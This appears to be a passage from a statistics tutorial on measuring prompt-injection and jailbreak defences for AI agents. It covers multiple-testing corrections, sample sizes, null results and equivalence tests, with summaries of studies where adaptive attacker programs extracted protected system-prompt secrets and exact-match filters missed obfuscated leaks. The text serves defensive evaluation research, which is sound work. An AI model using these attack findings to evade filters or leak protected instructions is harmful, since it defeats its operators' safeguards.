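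Each version had 540 runs but only 36 tools, and a name that makes the agent less cautious in one run may do so in all 15 runs with that tool. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tools at random and recalculates the difference each time. The 95% interval for the rise was 4.4 to 19.1 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 5.8 to 17.5. On the other two benchmarks, they changed the wording case by case, so they clustered by case.

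In MCPTox, one of those benchmarks, two of the altered versions turned out to be identical to each other in every case, yet attack success on GPT-5-mini was 1.0 points lower than on the original for one and 3.1 points lower for the other. A difference of two points in that experiment can evidently come from chance alone.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose the team with two defences has valid p-values for its eight primary tests of attack success, and that all eight estimates are drops. It can apply any of three standard procedures at the 5% level:

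- Bonferroni: accept every p-value at or below 0.05/8.
- Holm: sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6 and so on. Stop at the first failure and reject nothing from there on.
- Benjamini–Hochberg: sort the p-values the same way and compare the one in position k with k × 0.05/8. Find the last one that passes, and accept it together with all smaller ones, even any that missed their own thresholds.

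| Comparison | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, banking, first model | 0.001 | 0.00625, pass | 0.00625, pass | 0.00625, pass |
| Filter, e-mail, first model | 0.004 | 0.00625, pass | 0.00714, pass | 0.0125, pass |
| Prompt, banking, first model | 0.008 | 0.00625, fail | 0.00833, pass | 0.01875, pass |
| Filter, banking, second model | 0.012 | 0.00625, fail | 0.01, fail | 0.025, pass |
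| Prompt, e-mail, first model | 0.021 | 0.00625, fail | Stopped | 0.03125, pass |
| Filter, e-mail, second model | 0.034 | 0.00625, fail | Stopped | 0.0375, pass |
| Prompt, banking, second model | 0.047 | 0.00625, fail | Stopped | 0.04375, fail |
| Prompt, e-mail, second model | 0.30 | 0.00625, fail | Stopped | 0.05, fail |

Seven of the eight comparisons are significant without correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and six with Benjamini–Hochberg. All four counts are correct, but they support different claims.

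An uncorrected result supports a claim only about a single comparison that the team chose as its question beforehand. A claim such as "our defences worked in seven of eight settings" requires correction for multiple tests, because even if every defence were useless, eight comparisons would produce at least one false difference about a third of the time.

Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, so the team can report its list of significant comparisons and say that the method had at most a 5% chance of including any false positive. This guarantee holds however the tests are related. With Bonferroni, each of the eight tests has at most a 0.625% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is no more than the sum, 5%.

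Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose three of the eight comparisons have no real effect. If the procedure declares one of those three significant, it can have declared at most the five real effects significant before the first such error. At least three comparisons then remain, counting that one, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values falls that low is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. The same argument works for any number of real effects.

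Holm declares significant every result that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee. A team that only needs to know which results are significant therefore has no reason to prefer Bonferroni. Bonferroni's one practical advantage is its simple confidence intervals. For eight tests, the team computes 99.375% intervals instead of 95% ones, and all eight will contain their true values at least 95% of the time.

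Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. If neither defence had any effect, an average of 8 × 0.0375 = 0.3 p-values would fall below the sixth threshold. Six did, and 0.3 is 5% of six. This list suits a team that is choosing which settings to test again and can tolerate an occasional false positive. But the guarantee applies to the whole list, on average over many such lists, and not to a part that someone picks out. All four filter comparisons are among the six, for instance, but the team cannot conclude at the 5% level that the filter works in all four settings.

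The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence, which is hard to verify when the tests share runs. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or about 2.72. In this example, only the two smallest p-values meet the stricter thresholds.

Abuah applied these procedures to two sets of published results. One was the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where 134 submissions make 8,911 pairs. The other was a comparison of step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a test of language models.

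| Procedure | Leaderboard, each task independent | Leaderboard, each code repository one unit | Reasoning, 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,835 | 6,987 | 21 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 | 19 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 7,361 | 2,038 | 15 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 | 15 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 | 15 |

The two zeros do not mean that the systems are equally good, because no result could have passed. The leaderboard's tasks come from only 12 repositories, so the smallest p-value a sign-flip test can produce is 2/2^12, or about 0.0005, while Bonferroni's threshold for 8,911 tests is about 0.000006. Someone interested only in how the systems would do on more tasks from the same 12 repositories could also defend using the task, rather than the repository, as the unit. Neither number is much use unless readers are told which question it was calculated to answer.

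In the reasoning data, two of the 21 uncorrected results favoured direct answers, contrary to the claim being tested. Both had p-values just under 0.05, and neither remained significant after any of the corrections. A two-sided test can reject the null hypothesis in either direction, so a program that counts small p-values without checking the sign of the effect will count results like these as support for the claim.

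Karamchandani and colleagues corrected for multiple tests on only one of their three benchmarks, MCPTox. They applied Holm's procedure to five comparisons for each of two models, and one of the ten remained significant. In that comparison, on GPT-5-mini, names that openly described the threat lowered attack success by 8.4 points compared with neutral replacement names. A comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5 had p = 0.014, which is above the 0.01 threshold for the smallest of five p-values, and its corrected p-value was 0.068. Its reported interval, from −7.2 to −0.8 points, excludes zero because they did not correct the intervals. Corrected for five tests, it would run from roughly −8 to 0.3.

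The Agent Security Bench results had no correction, although they include 16 intervals for changes that left the threat intact, nine of which exclude zero. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that eight of the nine, all for renamed tools, would still exclude zero after a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests. The ninth, for rewritten tool descriptions on Claude Haiku 4.5, runs from 0.1 to 8.6 points and probably would not. The missing correction therefore does little to weaken the study's main claim, but it could mislead a reader who singles out the ninth result.

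### Correlated tests and fixed testing orders

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when tests are correlated, but they can then be stricter than necessary. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. Without correction, 19.2% of the 2,000 repetitions produced at least one false difference. Six independent tests would have given 26.5%, but these tests overlap because each model takes part in three of the six pairs. With Bonferroni's correction the rate was 4.2%, less than one percentage point below the permitted 5%, so correlation made the correction only slightly stricter than necessary in this case.

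A team whose tests overlap more than this can use resampling to measure the correlation and set a threshold to match. For the eight primary tests, one version works as follows:

1. Draw test cases at random with replacement, or whole tasks if cases are clustered, and keep every run of a drawn case together.
2. Recalculate the eight drops, and measure how far each has moved from its original estimate, in standard errors.
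3. Write down the largest of the eight movements.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The threshold is the value that the largest movement exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.

An original drop is significant if it exceeds that many standard errors. The threshold is about 2.73 for eight independent tests, almost exactly Bonferroni's value, and 1.96 for eight tests that always agree, the same as for a single test. If two comparisons share only their undefended runs, resampling helps little, raising the p-value threshold for each from 0.025 to about 0.027. It helps more with near-duplicates, such as a strict and a relaxed scoring of the same runs. It also needs a reasonable number of independent units, because drawing repeatedly from five tasks gives little information about other tasks.

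Testing in a fixed order avoids splitting the 5% significance level across tests. The team lists its tests in order before the experiment and runs each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. It can make a false claim only if the first comparison on the list that has no real effect comes out significant, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the team registers an order that tests the filter before the prompt and, for each defence, banking before e-mail, with the first model before the second in each. In that order, the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.004, 0.034, 0.008, 0.047, 0.021 and 0.30. The first seven pass, whereas only three passed under Holm, which gives the same family-wise guarantee. The team can also now write that the filter works in all four settings. If it had started with the prompt in e-mail on the second model, it would have had to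 stop at 0.30, and no result would have passed. A fixed order suits a team that knows which result matters most and has good reason to expect it. The guarantee holds only if the team chooses the order before seeing the p-values.

### Tests that keep arriving

The batch procedures require a complete list of p-values. A team that tests a new version of its filter every week has no complete list and does not know how many tests it will eventually run.

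Foster and Stine's alpha-investing handles this by treating the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses up part of the budget, and each significant result restores some. Abuah built a version into Tacet, a Python library that tracks the budget while an analysis runs. The budget starts at 0.025. Each test uses up half of what is left, whatever its result, and is significant if its p-value is no larger than the amount used. Each significant result adds 0.025 to the budget. The table applies this rule to the eight tests in the registered order.

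| Test | p-value | Stake | Supported? | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, banking, first model | 0.001 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0375 |
| Filter, banking, second model | 0.012 | 0.0188 | Yes | 0.0438 |
| Filter, e-mail, first model | 0.004 | 0.0219 | Yes | 0.0469 |
| Filter, e-mail, second model | 0.034 | 0.0234 | No | 0.0234 |
| Prompt, banking, first model | 0.008 | 0.0117 | Yes | 0.0367 |
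| Prompt, banking, second model | 0.047 | 0.0184 | No | 0.0184 |
| Prompt, e-mail, first model | 0.021 | 0.0092 | No | 0.0092 |
| Prompt, e-mail, second model | 0.30 | 0.0046 | No | 0.0046 |

The rule supports four results. If the same tests had arrived with the largest p-value first, the early failures would have used up the budget, and even the test with a p-value of 0.001 would have failed. On the coding leaderboard, with each repository counted as one unit, Tacet supported none of the 8,911 differences when Abuah took them in reading order, but a median of 28 in random orders.

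The method controls a variant of the false discovery rate, defined as the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings plus a constant (0.95 by default). This guarantee is weak for a small study. When Abuah simulated models of equal skill, every finding was false by construction, but the ratio was only 0.003 because there were so few findings. The guarantee is more useful over a long series of tests. If none of a team's filters works, the team will make at most about 0.026 false findings on average, however many versions it tries. The guarantee assumes that each p-value stays valid whatever the earlier results were, which Abuah could not verify for the leaderboard because all the comparisons share the same tasks.

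Tacet also enforces some of the rules from earlier sections. It stops with an error if an analyst applies an unpaired test to paired data, registers a plan after loading the results, or runs a one-sided test whose direction was not in the plan.

However, the accounting fails if an analyst deletes failed tests. Suppose the team removes each failure from its script and restores the stake used on it. After the first three successes, the failures at 0.034 and 0.047 no longer reduce the stake. When the team reaches the result at 0.021, the stake is 0.0242 instead of 0.0092, so that result becomes the fifth to count as supported.

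Deleting failed tests does much more damage over a longer series. The stake then never falls below 0.0125, so 100 tests of useless filters would produce at least 1.25 false findings on average, compared with 0.026 if every test is recorded. Abuah calculated that the controlled ratio passes 5% after five tests if there are no real effects, and after 4 to 15 tests in simulations built from the two published data sets. An analyst who opens a new account for every claim gets the same effect with less effort. Software that runs on the analyst's own computer cannot detect either trick. A registered list of tests helps because the deleted tests are still on it.

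Automated behaviour discovery makes the problem harder, because a language model both invents the hypotheses and tests them. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such systems at Google DeepMind. The discovering model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. Madras and colleagues retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and nearly 100% were false when the discovering model relied on its own judgement instead of a statistical test.

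Their remedy uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if the null is true. A payout of 50 dollars is strong evidence against the null. The discovering model can keep betting its winnings on new data because the product of successive e-values is also an e-value, which is not true of p-values. The e-BH procedure then works like Benjamini–Hochberg on the final payouts, and its guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related.

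Adding e-BH reduced the share of false patterns to about the 10% target, although the share stayed above the target on some tasks. It also removed an average of 36% of the true discoveries. With one common formula for converting p-values to e-values, basic e-BH at the 5% level would accept none of the filter team's eight comparisons. The comparison with p = 0.001 would have an e-value of only 16, and e-BH would need 160 to accept it alone.

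This drawback arises partly because e-BH requires a maximum number of hypotheses to be set in advance, and a generous maximum makes every threshold stricter. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses the system actually tested. To keep the guarantee, DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence for it is strong or its share of queries is used up. In its main form, DISCO also hides the target model's outputs from the part of the system that selects the next test, and gives that part only a rough measure of the strength of the evidence. At the same 10% target, DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with a guarantee.

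A security team could use such a method to search for weaknesses in its filter, and one false alarm in ten would be acceptable for that purpose. But the study's tasks concerned recipes, hedging and generated images, and a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts written by the model that discovered it.

### One model for all comparisons

A hierarchical model estimates all 24 comparisons together, on the assumption that the true effects vary around a common average, rather than testing each one separately and then requiring stronger evidence. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 observations per test.

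The model pulls each noisy estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. In a simple version, it multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the average drop is 10 points and each drop has a standard error of 4 points, roughly what 200 attempts with the defence and 200 without it would give.

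| Observed drop | Estimate if true drops have a spread of 3 points | Estimate if they have a spread of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 13.6 | 18 |
| 10 points | 10 | 10 |
| 0 points | 6.4 | 2 |

In practice the model estimates the average and the spread from the same data. If neither defence works, the observed drops will scatter around zero about as much as expected by chance. The estimate of the true spread will then be small, and the model will pull all 24 estimates close to zero, including the largest drop.

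Hierarchical models protect against false positives through shrinkage. Luettgau and colleagues write that their method needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because a single model estimates all the parameters at once. That reason is incomplete, because an ordinary regression does the same and its p-values still need correcting. Shrinkage does not cap the family-wise error rate at a fixed level, as Holm's method does at 5%, so a team that registered a family-wise guarantee cannot switch to a hierarchical model and claim the same guarantee.

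Shrinkage can also hide a weakness. Suppose the filter does nothing in e-mail on the second model, and the observed drop there is 0. If the true drops in the other settings have a spread of 3 points, the pooled analysis gives a drop of 6.4 points for this setting, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 11.1. A separate analysis of the setting gives an interval from −7.8 to 7.8. A deployer relying on the pooled estimate would conclude that the filter helps in the one place where it fails. The error comes from assuming that nothing sets this setting apart from the others, which is risky when attackers look for such exceptions. The team can reduce the risk by giving each suite and model its own average, and it should print the separate estimates next to the pooled ones.

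*Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) applies a narrower kind of pooling to prompt injection. Benchmarks often contain many near-copies of one attack, which can dominate the average. The paper's method groups attack prompts by similarity of meaning and gives each group a single success rate. It treats the number of groups as unknown, so nobody has to label the prompts by hand.

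Llewellyn and colleagues start by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A prompt that fails in all of 5 runs therefore has an estimated success rate of 1/7, or 14%. If it belongs to a group of three similar prompts that fail in all 15 runs, the estimate is 1/17, or 6%. Grouping prompts this way relies on similar prompts being equally effective, which is doubtful for a filter that one changed word can defeat. They also fit the model separately for each attack, so it does not combine evidence across a whole study. When they compared two kinds of language model, Transformers and the newer Mamba design, allowing for variation between runs made some differences less definite, but clear differences remained for some attacks.

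NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US standards institute, recommends considering models of this family. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested them on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, none of which measures security. They distinguish a system's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two systems can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A security team likewise has to choose whether to claim that its filter stops the attacks in AgentDojo or similar attacks in general.

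For the broader claim, the models gave narrower intervals than simple averages. NIST's *New Report*, an official summary of the work, adds that the models rely on more assumptions but offer ways to check some of them. According to Luettgau and colleagues, the team must also choose a distribution for the outcomes and starting assumptions about the effects, and check that the fitting algorithm has converged.

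Each of these choices can change a result, as Mandujano Reyes found when comparing six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three still did after Bonferroni or Holm. The first hierarchical model allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions, so it lost most of the benefit of pairing. Its standard error for a difference was 0.0157, compared with 0.0130 for the corrected model. The corrected model still confirmed only two of the three differences, because the third had p = 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. A team that plans to use a hierarchical model should register its exact formula, just as it would register a family of tests.

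## Sample size and what a null result can show

Corrections for multiple testing require stronger evidence, so a team that uses them needs more data to detect the same effect. With too little data, a team will usually get null results whether or not its defence works.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, showed how medical researchers misread null results. One trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that would have mattered to patients. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. Similarly, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had found a significant benefit,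 but the 24 trials together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

After almost any small experiment, a team can say that it detected no difference. To claim that any difference is too small to matter, it has to state the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against an undefended agent, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a filter that lowers this to 30%. If the attempts with and without the filter are independent, the usual approximation for the number needed on each side is:

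n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two success rates are p₁ and p₂. The value a is the number of standard errors the observed drop must be from zero to be significant, which is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value b sets the power, and b = 0.842 gives 80% power.

1. (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85
2. 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.45
3. (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01
4. 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01 = about 353 attempts on each side

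If the test is one of eight under Bonferroni's correction, its significance level falls from 5% to 0.625%. This raises the critical value, a, from 1.96 to 2.734 and the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 12.79, so the team needs about 576 attempts on each side.

| Attack success without and with the filter | Attempts per side, one test | Attempts per side, eight tests | Power of one test with 100 per side |
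|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 353 | 576 | 32% |
| 40% and 35% | 1,468 | 2,392 | 11% |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 703 | 27% |
| 4% and 2% | 1,138 | 1,855 | 13% |

To detect a drop half as large in the attack success rate, a team needs roughly four times as many attempts. Attacks that rarely succeed also take many attempts to study, because even a filter that stops half of the successful ones lowers the success rate by only a percentage point or two.

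An underpowered experiment can mislead even when its result is significant. With 100 attempts in each condition, an observed drop has to be at least 13 points to be significant, so if the true drop is 10 points, every significant result will overstate it.

For its eight primary tests, the team with two defences would need 576 attempts per setting for each of the filter, the prompt and the undefended agent, or 6,912 runs across the four settings. The runs may be affordable, but 576 different cases in one suite are harder to find, since the first version of AgentDojo had only 629 across all four suites.

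Running the same cases with and without the filter reduces the number of cases needed. For paired runs, the team replaces the bracket in the formula with the share of cases that change outcome, minus the square of the drop. If the filter stops attacks in 15% of cases and lets new ones through in 5%, then 20% of cases change and the drop is still 10 points. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01, or about 150 cases instead of 353. The team has to estimate the share that will change in advance, preferably from a pilot on separate cases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can estimate sample sizes by simulation when shared difficulty makes the results correlated.

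The team can also run each case several times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Evan Miller in which more responses per question lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeats only average out the randomness in a model's responses, so they add no information when the model always gives the same answer to the same input. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), which is about security tests of agents, calls such repeats replays rather than new draws.

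Leong reports that the memory-attack experiment, with 40 runs per condition, had a 21% chance of distinguishing a true attack success rate of 10% from one of 0%. If no attacks succeed in one condition, at least 6 of 40 must succeed in the other for Fisher's exact test to reach the 5% level, and a 10% success rate produces only 4 on average. Forty runs were enough to test the defences Leong expected, which remove a capability altogether, and every measured effect was either at most 2.5 percentage points or at least 97.5. Leong therefore warns readers to be careful with null results for defences that might work only partially.

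### When no attack succeeds

Security papers often report that no attack got past a defence. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 attempts produce no successes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.95%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.6%. For more than about 30 attempts, the one-sided bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

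*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The 3% upper bound assumes that the 100 attacks are independent. If they are ten variants of each of ten templates, and all variants of a template succeed or fail together, the upper bound is 26%.

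The upper bound from a null result applies only to attacks like those in the sample. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the injected text and whether it waits for a condition before taking effect. Nine benchmarks together left 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories untested. No attacks had succeeded on 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace suite, but some succeeded on new variants of those cases that Chang and colleagues generated. Zero successes in 40 gives an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate, but that bound does not apply to the variants.

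Attackers who adapt cause a bigger problem because their chance of success changes as they learn. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested ways of protecting secrets in a system prompt. Their attacker program sent ten attacks per round and used the replies to write the next ten. Five of the defences each faced 250 attacks with no leak that the researchers scored as critical, though smaller leaks occurred. The rule of three would put the rate of critical leaks below 1.2% per attack. In longer campaigns, all five had critical leaks after 39 to 277 rounds. Scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign, then jumped in a single round, so the early rounds gave little warning.

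The strongest current models also resist fewer attacks when the attacker has a larger budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

For adaptive attacks, the independent unit is the whole campaign. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run one trial and not a hundred. Deep and colleagues ran six campaigns of 500 rounds against systems with an output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, and recorded no leaks. Six clean campaigns give an upper bound of 39% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed. (The filter and the scoring program both search for exact text, so neither would notice a secret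 spelled backwards.)

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, also calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it produces harmful output at a worrying rate p, and under the other it does so at half that rate, which counts as acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n prompts and no harmful output, it is:

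[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the reader's initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The table is for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and a reader who starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely.

| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Chance that the worrying rate is true, after no harmful output | After one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
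| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence about harms that a worrying model would produce once in 100 prompts, but nearly worthless for harms that it would produce once in 10,000. To shift the odds tenfold, a clean benchmark needs 458 prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur therefore argues against both treating clean benchmarks as proof of safety and dismissing them altogether.

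Kaur also writes that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. This is correct but easy to misread, because at a worrying rate of 1% both results favour the acceptable hypothesis. A model with the worrying rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful output is fewer than expected under either hypothesis.

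If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half the worrying rate, a clean result would shift the odds by the same factor with about half as many prompts, but testing for rare harms would still require thousands.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than getting a clean result on one model. Kaur simulated such comparisons for eight evaluation suites, assuming that one model produced harmful output 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. The power to detect this difference ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. The sample-size formula gives the same number for a one-sided test, which uses a critical value of 1.645. A two-sided test would take 4,670 prompts per model.

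Kaur assumed the same 1% rate for every suite, so power differs only with the number of prompts. The suites with the lowest and highest power do not try to elicit harm. XSTest, at 14.9%, uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, at 59.3%, is a multiple-choice test. HarmBench and AdvBench, which do contain harmful requests, had power of 18.7% and 22.6%.

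The simulation treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts, but evaluators normally give both models the same ones. This pairing helps most when the safer model fails on half of the prompts that the other model fails on, and on no others. To find a significant difference, an exact one-sided test then needs at least five prompts on which only the less safe model fails, and a suite of about 1,340 prompts has an 80% chance of producing them. That is far fewer than 3,679, but still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

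Similarity between prompts reduces the effective sample size. If a suite is made up of families of 25 prompts, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Published results often leave out what readers need for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which answered 328 prompts five times each. Evaluators flagged four prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. Users receive single responses, however, and readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful because the report does not say how many of the 1,640 were.

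The same reasoning applies to adaptive attacks, with the campaign as the unit. Suppose an attack procedure breaks 90% of weak systems but only 10% of sound ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. If the procedure also breaks 85% of sound systems, one failed campaign lowers those odds by only a third. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and evaluators would have to measure the real ones. They can estimate how often the procedure breaks weak systems by running it on a system known to have the weakness, which Kaur says almost no laboratory reports doing.

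### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual method, known as two one-sided tests:

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin, such as 5 points in either direction.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is 5 points or more in one direction.
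3. Test the hypothesis that it is 5 points or more in the other direction.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

Equivalently, the team can calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. The tests need no correction for multiple testing because both must reject.

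Suppose the team suspects that its rewritten prompt makes no practical difference to attack success in one setting. The table shows four possible experiments, all with a margin of 5 points.

| Attempts per side | Successes without and with the prompt | Drop | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 480 and 464 | 1 point | 0.54 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Equivalent |
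| 200 | 60 and 58 | 1 point | 0.83 | −6.5 to 8.5 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 3,000 and 2,800 | 2 points | 0.002 | 0.9 to 3.1 | Equivalent, despite a real difference |
| 400 | 120 and 72 | 12 points | Below 0.001 | 7.1 to 16.9 | Different |

The first two experiments found the same drop, and it is not statistically significant in either. Only the larger experiment supports the claim that the prompt makes no practical difference. Its two one-sided equivalence tests give p-values of 0.007 and 0.0001, compared with 0.19 and 0.09 for the smaller experiment. The smaller experiment has the higher p-value in the test for a difference, so a high p-value in that test is not evidence of equivalence.

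In the third experiment the prompt almost certainly has an effect, but one too small to matter to the team. The fourth interval lies entirely outside the margin. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, used the same three verdicts (equivalent, different and inconclusive) and set its margin for success rates at 3 points in advance.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If attacks succeed 30% of the time with and without the prompt, the team needs about 1,440 attempts on each side for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. If the prompt actually lowers attack success by 4 points, the team needs about 25,000 on each side, because the test has to distinguish a 4-point difference from a 5-point one. Pairing helps here too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) stresses that the sample size for paired runs depends on how often the two outcomes differ,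 regardless of the benchmark's difficulty. If the prompt changes the outcome in 10% of cases, equally often in each direction, about 340 cases are enough.

### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on consequences, as does the smallest effect that matters in a falsification criterion. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. Some fields have agreed on a margin. Drug regulators, for example, accept a generic drug if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its level in the body to the original drug's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

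Security evaluations have no such standard. When attacks rarely succeed, the equivalence margin should be a ratio, as should the threshold in a falsification criterion. If attacks succeed 4% of the time without a filter, a perfect filter would count as equivalent to no filter in a large enough experiment with a margin of 5 percentage points.

For usefulness, only a loss matters, because a filter that helps the agent finish more tasks is not a problem. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers can drop one of the two bounds in such cases. The remaining test checks only whether the loss is below 5 points.

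The team also has to register the interval's confidence level. The filter's falsification criterion used 95% intervals, which are stricter than the 90% intervals used in an equivalence test. In the earlier example with 400 ordinary tasks, the 95% interval for lost usefulness ended at 5.6 points, above the limit of 5. A 90% interval would have ended at 4.8, and the filter would have passed.

A margin chosen after the results proves much less, because anyone can find a margin just wide enough for a given data set to pass. In the table's inconclusive experiment, that margin would be 8.5 points. The team may report that its data exclude a difference of 8.5 points or more, which is useful to a reader with a limit of 10. It should not report that the prompt is "equivalent within 8.5 points", because that implies someone decided beforehand that a difference of 8 points was negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge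 Version Shift* (2026) follows this rule by calling its after-the-fact margins exclusion bounds and treating a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any defensible margin.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested whether prompt injection attacks work better when they contain the special markers that structure a chat. Before the runs, the study specified a sample of 400 cases, a power calculation and, for each follow-up experiment, the outcome that would count against the claim. Because longer attack texts might have an effect of their own, it also specified in advance a margin for treating that effect as negligible.

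### Estimates that could not settle the question

Many security evaluations require language models to grade the output of other models. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording the instruction changed the verdicts of 25 such judges on 880 items across four tasks. Each judge also received identical instructions twice, because judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same request. The effect of rewording is the agreement between two wordings minus the agreement between two identical requests, so a value of −0.05 means that rewording lowers agreement by 5 percentage points.

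For each combination of judge and task, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that the data had an 80% chance of detecting. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula. In 36 of the 87 usable combinations, the estimated effect was smaller than this minimum. Bellibatlu and colleagues call these results uninformative rather than null and do not present them as evidence that a judge is stable.

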